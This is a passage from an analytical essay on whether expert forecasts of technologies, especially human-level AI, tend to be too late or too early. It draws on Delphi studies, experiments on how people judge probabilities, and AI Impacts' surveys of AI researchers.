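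Fusion researchers have a partial defence because some of their dates depended on funding, a condition that people quoting the forecasts usually leave out. A 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration put a demonstration plant at about 1990 with the largest budget and at "never" with the smallest.

AI has similar cases. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". The same year, the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him giving a more extreme forecast, of a machine with average human intelligence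 in three to eight years. Minsky maintained that he had been misquoted, so the evidence for that forecast is about as weak as the evidence for Fermi's fifty years.

The embarrassing forecasts about flight and fission gave dates that were too late, while those about fusion and AI gave dates that were too early. This pattern is almost bound to happen. Once somebody has built a machine, most of the wrong forecasts from the last few years before it will be too late. Until then, the only forecasts anyone can prove wrong are those whose date has passed, and these were all too early. Experts will therefore look too cautious to someone who collects failures from solved problems, and too hopeful to someone who collects them from unsolved ones. Yudkowsky concedes part of this when he says that people also called flight decades away when it was decades away, but hardly anyone quotes those correct forecasts.

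A fairer test would take a large set of forecasts, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and score them all. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists several efforts to score past technology forecasts, the earliest from 1969. One, by Richard Albright (2002), examined a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Albright's judges thought that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true in time, but that fewer than half of those in other fields had.

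The wrong forecasts on that list were too early. They could hardly have been too late, because Kahn and Wiener were listing what they expected to see by 2000, and a technology they wrongly thought was a century away wouldn't appear. Measuring a bias toward late dates would require scoring distant forecasts too.

### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Armstrong and Sotala's collection is closer to a fair sample, because it includes many predictions whose dates were still in the future. They started from 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Predictions often differed by fifty years. The 15 whose dates had already passed showed much the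 same pattern as the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable both from non-experts and from people who had already been proved wrong.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor reached a date. In that column, "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

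Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He still thought experts were poor predictors of AI, because they disagree widely, many of their predictions have failed, and psychological research on expertise suggests that skill at such predictions is very hard to acquire. These are good reasons to distrust an expert's date, but they don't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

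Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, the people trying to build general intelligence gave mostly near dates, and people outside the field gave the latest ones. We would see this pattern if ignorance pushed dates later, but also if optimists were more likely to become AGI researchers. In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts found that AGI researchers' predictions since 2000 had a median of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. According to the discussion guide to Bostrom's book, the AGI researchers may simply have understood the subject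 better.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Short predictions can be proved wrong sooner, so failed predictions should look shorter than the whole set even if people's habits never change. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with a made-up history, and here is a version with numbers. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all the predictions. If failed predictions look the same as the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent predictions must have been shorter than old ones.

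However, when AI Impacts compared predictions directly, those from before and after 2000 looked much alike. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave timelines shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If these six came from the same distribution as the rest, they would all fall below the median less than 2% of the time.

Those six give a misleading picture of the early field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers, and their median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough because the survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that many researchers expected a long wait when the best-known names were promising a short one. Nobody had built AGI by 2022, so the respondents who said fifty years hadn't been too cautious.

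AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that AI predictions are probably too early, by roughly decades. It attributes less than a decade of this bias to the selective publication of exciting predictions and around two decades to the tendency of optimists to become experts. Part of the evidence is a comparison of public statements with surveys of similar groups. The survey medians ranged from two years earlier than the public statements to 23 years later, and were typically about a decade later.

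Surveys mostly produced later dates than volunteered predictions did, which counts against the idea that experts give late dates in public to protect their reputations. The comparison is imperfect because the people who volunteer predictions aren't the same people who answer surveys. AI Impacts was also comparing the groups with each other, since there was no arrival date to check them against. If AGI comes early enough, the "optimists" will have been right or even too cautious.

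### The twenty-sided die

AI Impacts noted that forecasters whose predictions stay the same number of years ahead, decade after decade, could be ignoring the evidence, but that some reasonable forecasts also follow this pattern. The die-rolling comment on Yudkowsky's essay shows how, and it is the best reply to the anecdotes because it holds even if they are true.

The roller, who is waiting for a 1, has a 95% chance of failing each time, so the chance that he is still waiting after n rolls is 0.95ⁿ. That falls to 51% after thirteen rolls and 49% after fourteen, so the median wait is 14 rolls, shorter than the average of 20 because a few waits are very long. Just before each successful roll, he would still say "I expect twenty more." Someone who studied only those moments would think he was hopeless at forecasting, though nobody could forecast the rolls better.

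Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a median arrival time of fifty years, with a constant hazard rate. The chance that it arrives within two years is then 2.7%. If she gives the same forecast for 37 unrelated technologies and is perfectly calibrated, about one of them will arrive within two years. People will quote that forecast, as they quote the Wrights', and will have little reason to quote the other 36.

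Unlike people rolling dice, inventors get hints about how close they are to success. The Wrights had their wind-tunnel results by the end of 1901 and a much better glider in 1902, and anyone who knew about both should have raised their estimate of the chance of powered flight in the next year or two. Yudkowsky himself thinks that Fermi no longer considered fission power distant three months before running his reactor. So if "fifty years" was Wilbur's honest median in August 1901, the comparison with a die makes his forecast reasonable, but it wouldn't if he had said the same thing a year later. People who didn't know about the Wrights' work had a better excuse for not changing their forecast, although they should have allowed for the possibility that someone was making progress without their knowledge.

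The die analogy also doesn't justify near certainty that success won't come in the next several years. With a constant hazard rate, a median of fifty years implies a 13% chance of success within ten years, so a forecaster who puts that chance below 1% needs a reason, such as a needed factory that will take fifteen years to build.

"Not within our lifetime" is harder to defend than "fifty years". If Wilbur meant that he was 99% sure nobody would fly in the next forty years, and thought flight equally likely in each of those years, he was giving each year a chance of about one in 4,000. One disappointing summer can't justify odds that low, especially since that summer's glider had just broken the distance record. If he meant only that flight would probably come after his death, his forecast was defensible.

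If the New York Times editors were serious, their forecast was far worse. With an average wait of a million years and a constant hazard rate, the chance of success within 69 days is about one in five million. A forecaster who gave an event a 3% chance may just have been unlucky if it happens, but if she gave it one in five million, it is much more likely that her reasoning was wrong.

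## Delphi surveys and experiments on how people answer questions about dates

A Delphi survey is better evidence than a collection of famous remarks, because its organisers put the same questions to a whole panel and record every answer before anyone knows the outcome. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, including the reasons people gave for unusual ones, and ask them to answer again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, invented the procedure because a loud speaker in a meeting can prevail over someone with a better argument, as Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method*.

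Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes the first published Delphi, in which six panels answered questions about science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. The 82 participants, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered four questionnaires roughly two months apart.

The science panel first listed 49 inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each panellist gave the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate each panellist's median date for each invention. They then reported the median of those dates and the quartiles, which are the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the panel. "Never" counted as later than any year, so it could be a quartile or even the panel's median.

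| Development | Panel median | Quartiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970 to 1983 | On target, according to Gordon |
| Ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 | 1970 to 1978 | On target, according to Gordon |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | No power plant by 2025 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | No such machine by 2000 |
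| Limited control of the weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | A big miss, according to Gordon |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | A big miss, according to Gordon |
| Teaching by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997 to never | Not achieved |

Gordon based his list of successes on what he calls a cursory review and gives no dates, so the list shows that the panels named the right inventions but not that they got the timing right. The technologies on his list of misses all failed to arrive when the panels expected them. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 also included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. These forecasts were too early, which counts against a bias toward late dates. However, as with Kahn and Wiener's list, the question left little room for forecasts that were too late, because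 it asked the science panel for inventions feasible within fifty years.

The last row of the table shows how misleading a panel's median can be. A quarter of the panel gave the invention at least an even chance of arriving by 1997, and about another quarter thought it would never arrive. The median of 2600 makes the panel look confident of a very long wait, when the panel as a whole had no idea when the invention would arrive and perhaps none of its members believed in that date.

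Some dates also changed a lot between rounds. The panel's median for widely accepted drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the organisers reworded the question and passed on people's reasons. A minority had argued that it would take fifty years or more, partly because research had barely begun. That argument is close to "I don't see how to do it", and most of the panel didn't find it persuasive. The IQ question was at first a vaguer one about intelligent machines, and about a quarter of the automation panel answered "never". Once the organisers specified a test and a score, the upper quartile fell to 2025 and then to 2000.

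*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) argues that people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Some of the late dates in the RAND study came from avoidable uncertainty, since panellists were unsure what the question meant.

### Spread and distance

Gordon and Helmer noticed that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the wait until the median date, and that the median lay about a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. If the median date was 36 years away, the quartiles would be about 24 and 60 years away. The dates are right-skewed, and the panellists disagree more about distant events than about near ones.

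Joseph Martino checked this in 1970 against more than forty Delphi forecasts. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) reports that he found that when a single panel answered related questions, its members nearly always disagreed more about events further in the future. He found no consistent relation across different panels or unrelated events. He also examined dates for 1,500 events from a Delphi run by the company TRW, and the answers fitted a lognormal distribution very well after he put the events on a common scale.

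Experts' dates spread out more for distant events, but only in proportion to the wait. In Gordon and Helmer's data, the earliest quarter of the panel gave dates up to about two-thirds of the way to the median, so the lower quartile was about ten years away when the median was fifteen, and about 33 when the median was fifty. The wider spreads don't show that experts handle ignorance properly, because they didn't reach back into the near years.

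The quartiles also measure how much the panellists disagreed with each other, rather than how unsure each one was. Gordon and Helmer got a measure of that uncertainty by asking three of the panels for the years by which they were 50% and 90% confident that each event would have happened. The 90% year was typically only 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year.

That is a narrow forecast. With a constant hazard rate, the wait for 90% is 3.3 times the median, and under the t/(t + M) formula for pure ignorance it is nine times the median. Here is what each would imply for an event with a median 36 years away:

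| Forecast | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| A typical panellist's own uncertainty | 0.3% |
| The same, plus the disagreement among panellists | 6% |
| Constant hazard rate | 18% |
| t/(t + M) | 22% |

The first two figures assume lognormal distributions, and Gordon and Helmer didn't ask for a 10% date that could confirm them. Still, even after feedback showed panellists that their colleagues disagreed by decades, they apparently gave almost no chance of an early arrival. This is the best evidence so far for the error of assigning too little probability to the near years. It isn't conclusive, because the panellists may have known about real obstacles, and the study focused on developments that people could extrapolate from the present.

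The feedback made the panels agree more. By the final round, the gap between the quartiles had typically shrunk to five-eighths of its original size. Gordon and Helmer admitted that seeing other people's answers puts mild social pressure on panellists, so some may have moved without learning anything. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert judgements whose true answers later became known and concluded that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well a panel performs. For example, three-quarters of the panel that forecast fusion gave it at least an even chance by 2000, but it didn't happen by then.

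Another of Martino's analyses, also described by Linstone and Turoff, bears more directly on what individuals do when they are unsure. The TRW panellists had given dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and Martino found that most were earlier than their colleagues on all three dates or later on all three. Someone who responds to ignorance by widening a forecast should give an earlier 10% date and a later 90% date. The panellists differed mainly in where they put the whole forecast, though the differences were modest and even the optimists were pessimistic about some events. Martino's comparison didn't include what each panellist knew, so we can't tell whether the late ones knew less.

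### Do people who know less give later dates?

Linstone and Turoff made a claim much like Yudkowsky's four decades before his essay. They wrote that long-range forecasts tend to be too pessimistic because "in the long term no solution is apparent", and that short-range forecasts tend to be too optimistic because the solution is obvious and people underestimate the work of implementing it. Their example was nuclear energy, which seemed far off in 1920 and within reach by 1949. In 1964 General Electric expected fast breeder reactors by 1970, but by the time of the handbook that date had slipped to the 1980s. An earlier writer, Buschmann, had proposed investigating the pattern, which would justify shortening forecasts of more than about ten years and lengthening the others.

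Robert Ament then compared the 1964 RAND study with a similar one from 1969. Every item that the first study had placed before 1980 moved later, and two-thirds of those it had placed after 1980 moved earlier. Linstone and Turoff took this as support for Buschmann, but chance errors would produce the same pattern. Suppose the best estimate for two inventions is 1980, and one panel says 1970 for the first and 1990 for the second. A new panel that makes independent errors will probably move both dates toward 1980, even if neither panel has any bias related to distance. Ament was also comparing forecasts with other forecasts, so inventions that arrived early would have dropped out of the comparison, because the 1969 panel had no reason to forecast them.

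Grabbe and Pyke compared 90 forecasts about information processing with what happened. The forecasts came due between 1968 and 1972, and 82 of them came from a single US Navy project. Advances that the panellists expected in four or five years tended to arrive sooner. This contradicts the idea that short-range forecasts are too optimistic, but it may support the claim that ignorance pushes experts toward long timelines. Most of the panellists worked in government laboratories, which Linstone and Turoff suggest may have been further from the leading edge than industry and universities. If so, the people who knew less gave dates that were too late. Another possible explanation, also from Linstone and Turoff, is that the forecasters and the people checking the forecasts meant different things by "available".

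A proper test needs a record of how much each respondent knew. The 1964 study did not collect one, and Gordon and Helmer regretted that answers from people who knew little about an item had diluted those of the experts. They suggested that future panellists rate their own competence on each question. Norman Dalkey and colleagues later tested self-ratings with 282 university students answering factual questions, and found that groups with higher ratings were more accurate.

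Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used self-ratings from two large technology Delphis, held in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. The more people said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it, including about whether the innovation would be realised. This fits the claim, which predicts that people who know less will be more pessimistic. Among the experts who rated their own knowledge highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government.

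Tichy interprets this as a bias among the experts. He thinks they are too involved in their own fields and underestimate the problems of realising an innovation and getting people to adopt it. But the Austrian survey used a standard horizon of fifteen years, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), so most of that period still lay ahead when he wrote. A gap between two groups doesn't show which is wrong, or that knowledge caused the optimism. Optimists may be more likely to enter a field, as AI Impacts suspected of AGI researchers.

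Tichy found that the top experts' optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, which fits the claim badly. If people name late dates because they can't see how to do something, the gap between top experts and everyone else should be widest for pioneering inventions, where only an insider could have any idea of the method. For the innovations where Tichy found the most optimism, the method is usually known, and the hard part is getting people to use it. The less expert respondents may have been more realistic about that.

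### Equal shares and "fifty-fifty"

Laboratory experiments can show what people do when they have to give a number but know little about the subject. The results often depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for each category they are offered, a result psychologists call *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. In earlier experiments, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. That wording suggests two possibilities, so answers leaned toward one half. They asked others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, and those answers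 leaned toward one seventh.

Partition dependence is real but probably smaller than the first experiments implied. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that most of the scenarios again showed partition dependence. Of the eleven effects Ding and Feldman estimated, seven went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

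For a forecast of a date, the categories are periods of time, and the person who writes the form chooses them. Here is what happens if someone who knows nothing gives every period an equal share:

| Periods on the form, in years from now | Chance within ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–50, later | 40% | 15 years |
| 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50, later | 17% | 30 years |
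| 0–50, 50–100, 100–200, later | 5% | 100 years |

(The last 5% assumes an even spread within the first fifty years.) Partition dependence can therefore push a date in either direction. Gordon and Helmer's form had short early periods, such as 1965 to 1968, and a long late one from 1997 to 2013, so an ignorant panellist using it would have tended toward an early date.

People who know something about the subject are affected too, to a lesser degree. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and an equal share for each option. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 5% chance of an invention within ten years, and equal shares make up 30% of her answer. If she fills in the form with six periods, she will answer 8.5%. If she is asked a yes-or-no question about whether the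 invention will arrive within ten years, she will answer 18.5%. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found a similar effect when people distributed enjoyable experiences over future periods. Partition dependence was weaker among people with more experience telling the options apart. They studied choices rather than forecasts, but if the same holds for dates, the answers of ignorant people will depend most on the form.

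Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff found that some people answer "50%" to mean "I don't know", as in the expression "fifty-fifty". This matters most for a *fixed-years question*, which names a year and asks for the probability that the event has happened by then. The habit moves the apparent median toward whatever year the questioner picked. A person who answers 50% to "by 2036?" appears to have a median ten years away. If they had given the same answer about 2126, their median would appear to be a hundred years away.

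Answering 50% to mean "I have no idea" can distort a survey's average even if few people do it. If 80 respondents believe there is a 10% chance within ten years, and another 20 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 18%, though the median is still 10%. A *fixed-probability question*, which names a probability such as 50% and asks for the year, prevents people from answering this way, but it forces someone with no idea to invent a date. AI researchers also answer the two kinds of question differently.

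### Narrow intervals and distant events

Equal shares and "fifty-fifty" would both tend to raise the chance people give to a surprising event in the next few years. *Overprecision*, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, has the opposite effect. In the longest-running survey of professional economic forecasters, respondents were on average 53% confident in their predictions but right only 23% of the time.

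Overprecision can create the error that Yudkowsky complains about without moving the median. If Karl, the engineer with no idea how to build his machine, made his 80% interval half as wide on a log scale, it would run from 18 to 89 years. His median would stay at 40 years, but the chance he gives to the next ten years would fall from 13% to 1.4%. So an expert can come to deny that something might happen soon without any tendency to give late dates. An expert with a median of five years who makes the same mistake will be too sure that it won't take several decades.

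Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin (2004) found that people who judged how likely a given range was to contain the right answer were much less overconfident than people who produced their own ranges. This suggests that an expert who says "between 2060 and 2090" might give a noticeable probability to the years before 2036 if asked about them directly.

*Psychological distance* pushes dates later more clearly than any other effect psychologists have studied. Cheryl Wakslak, Yaacov Trope and others have found that people connect improbable events with distant times and places, and probable events with near ones. An expert who can't picture how a machine would work may feel that it is improbable, and so place it far in the future. But the finding supports only the step from improbable to distant. It doesn't show that people feel an event is improbable whenever they don't know how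 it would come about.

A study of real forecasts gives some support to both steps. Gerald Salancik examined the reasons panellists gave for their dates in a Delphi on computer applications. Linstone and Turoff explain that he counted the statements for and against each application on feasibility, benefits and cost. The panel gave earlier dates to applications with more in their favour, and the three factors mattered about equally. So doubts about feasibility went with later dates, which may be reasonable, since harder things usually take longer. But doubts about whether an application was worth developing had a similar effect, and they had nothing to do with ignorance of the method.

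None of these experiments varied how much people knew about a technology and then measured the dates they gave. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note that research on forecasting skill has concentrated on accuracy and hasn't fully dealt with timing. An experimenter could easily design a direct test by describing an obscure invention from the past, telling only half of the participants how far its inventors had got by a certain year, and asking everyone for the dates by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of succeeding. If ignorance only widens a forecast, the uninformed group should give an earlier 10% date and a later 90% date than the informed group. If ignorance makes people deny that an invention will come soon, even the uninformed group's 10% date should be later, including for inventions that were about to succeed.

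## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four large surveys since 2016 asking AI researchers when they expect advances in AI. The respondents are the kind of people Yudkowsky had in mind, and the main question is about a machine that nobody knew how to build at the time of the surveys.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 responses. The second, in 2022, went to people who had published at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from October 2023, which covered six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey in 2024.

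Someone can be skilled at AI research without knowing when AI will match people. Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about that date. Researchers in industry were much less likely to answer than other researchers, so the survey may underrepresent the people closest to the most advanced systems.

The surveys ask about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the dates at which the respondents' average forecast reached 10% and 50%:

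| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each column shows what researchers believed in that year. The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 but no later systems, so their estimate of 2047 is out of date.

The HLMI median moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that probably didn't cause the drop, because respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. The drop looks more like a reaction to a surprising year than part of a steady trend, since the FAOL median moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same two periods.

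### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two parameters, shape and scale, to each respondent's three points. They then average all respondents' probabilities for each future year and report the year in which the average reaches 50% as the headline date.

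The 2023 respondents' averaged forecast put a reasonable share of the probability on the near years. Its median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 24 years away. With a constant hazard rate, that median implies a 10% chance within 3.6 years, and the forecast reached 10% in about four. The median for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 93 years away, which implies a 10% chance within 14 years, and the forecast reached 10% in 14. So the researchers as a group gave late median dates without denying that the events could come soon.

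Individual researchers may still have been doing so. An average of 10% by 2027 could come from a thousand people who each say 10%, or from a hundred who are certain and nine hundred who rule it out. The averaged curve mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement among them, as the quartiles in the RAND study did.

Other ways of combining the answers are equally defensible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) took the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, and drew one curve from the two. This reduces the influence of outliers and makes the curve steeper, but hardly changes the 50% date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed Grace's data with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and took the median across people instead of the mean.

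### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) therefore can't come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the 2023 respondents' median forecast for FAOL was 69 years later than for HLMI, and the gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. Grace's team randomly assigned the questions, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

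Both questions tell people to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both add "Think feasibility, not adoption". For anyone who followed these instructions, jobs that society would reserve for humans and slow adoption by employers were no reason to give different dates. After testing the questions on researchers, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people read FAOL as a question about adoption anyway. They also suggest that the word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind when "task" may not.

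An answer from the 2016 survey counts against all of these explanations. Before the FAOL question, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do four jobs, including AI researcher. Respondents put automation of that job alone 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had gone to university, but put HLMI only 45 years away. AI research involves little physical work, is not reserved for humans by custom, and would presumably be automated quickly by AI companies once the technology existed. In 2023 the team also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics.

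Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question might have been allowing for wars and collapses. Suppose the two milestones are the same event, with a constant hazard rate and a median of 24 years if science isn't disrupted. To move the median to 93 years, there would have to be a nearly 3% chance every year that science halts permanently, which makes a halt about as likely as the milestone itself. Even then, the chance of FAOL by 2037 would be 28%, but respondents gave it 10%, so fear of disruption can't explain both that answer and the 93-year median.

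The remaining possible explanation is the list of jobs. A respondent can answer a question about "every task" by extending a trend, without picturing any particular task, but to answer one about her own job she has to imagine a machine doing it, and she may find that she can't. If so, the extra decades come from "I don't see how to do the thing", and the gap is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim. But she could just as well be giving a later date because she knows her job's difficulties better than anyone, or because she overestimates them. An experimenter could find out whether the list matters by asking half the respondents about FAOL without it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

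Whatever the cause, these dates can't rest on much knowledge, because a change of wording that should have made no difference moved the median by 69 years. Setting an easier milestone also had almost no effect, though it should have mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, machines had to outdo the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks, and the median date was 2060. For the 2016 respondents, who had to consider every task, the date was 2058 when Zhang and colleagues combined the answers in the same way.

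Journalists usually quote the HLMI date, so the public hears the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. If we assume a constant hazard rate for each of the two 2023 curves and weight them equally, the median is about 2067.

### Years and probabilities

Grace's team also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions, which asked when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half got fixed-years questions, which asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the median was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The team gave the two halves equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

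Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Asking about fixed probabilities made timelines 43% shorter, not 57% shorter as they report. Their regression gives a coefficient of −0.570 on the logarithm of the waiting time, and e^(−0.570) is 0.57, so timelines were 57% as long. The result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made, which they ask anyone citing it to mention. But the effect has appeared in every one of Grace's surveys that they describe, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

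The fixed-years format can produce a late median that the respondent never stated. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so her median comes from extending a fitted curve beyond her last answer. The best-fitting gamma curve crosses 50% after about 70 years. If she had said 10%, 20% and 40%, it would cross after about 53. Few people could say whether 5% or 10% better fits their view of the next decade, but small differences of that kind move the median by about 17 years.

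If a researcher gets the fixed-probability question instead, she has to name the year by which she sees a 50% chance, and she may well choose one within her own career. She also can't answer with a series of small percentages, which is an easy way to express doubt about an unfamiliar machine.

The direction of the effect is surprising, because people who answered "fifty-fifty" for lack of an idea would have made the fixed-years median earlier. A stronger effect must have outweighed this. It could be the caution about near years that Yudkowsky complains of, or fixed-probability questions could push people to give dates that are too early. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

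### What individuals answered

The averages can't show whether the people who know least give the latest dates. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of individual curves, which vary enormously, but they report neither a typical width nor any correlation between width and median. They have published the anonymised answers, so others can calculate both. A ratio, such as the wait until 90% probability divided by the wait until 10%, would measure width better than the number of years between the two dates, which tends to be larger for late forecasts simply because they are late.

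An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives some idea of how widely answers varied. It questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. Its definition of HLMI was less demanding than Grace's, requiring only a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table shows each group's median answers.

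| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% | Wait for 90%, as a multiple of the wait for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 1.9 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 1.9 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2.2 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 1.5 |

The multiples are rough, because the typical 50% answer and the typical 90% answer may come from different people. But they are close to the 1.8 from the RAND panels and far below the 3.3 that a constant hazard rate would give or the 9 that pure ignorance would give. The most cited authors put their median for HLMI 37 years away and were apparently 90% sure it would arrive no more than twenty years after that date.

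The respondents were less extreme about the near term. In every group, at least half of those who gave a year put the chance at 10% or more within about eleven years, which is hard to call a denial that the machine could come soon. But a lognormal curve through the overall medians for 10% (2022) and 50% (2040) gives about 2.5% for the first five years, while pure ignorance with the same median would give 16%. The 2.5% is low for people who didn't know how anyone would build the machine, though in 2013 they could reasonably have thought that five years was too short for any method.

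Few respondents ruled HLMI out. Müller and Bostrom let people click "never" instead of giving a year, and 2 did so for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Those 28 didn't necessarily think HLMI would never come, since anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that it is impossible should click "never" for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians, so if everyone answered, the 90% date of 2075 for the whole sample is about the 42nd percentile of all answers, and the true median is later. Grace's 2023 survey recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Gamma curves fit such answers badly in any case, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

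Müller and Bostrom also came close to testing the claim directly. Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About a third of the respondents (32.5%) ticked "Other method(s) currently completely unknown", which nearly amounts to saying "I don't see how to do it". If ignorance of the method makes people name late dates, these respondents should have given later dates than the rest. Müller and Bostrom looked for relationships between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting.

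The result isn't decisive, because people could tick several boxes, and someone who ticked "completely unknown" may also have favoured a known method. Some answers also suggest that people were careless with the list. About 18%, or roughly thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet nearly all of them must then have given a year by which they thought HLMI was at least 10% likely.

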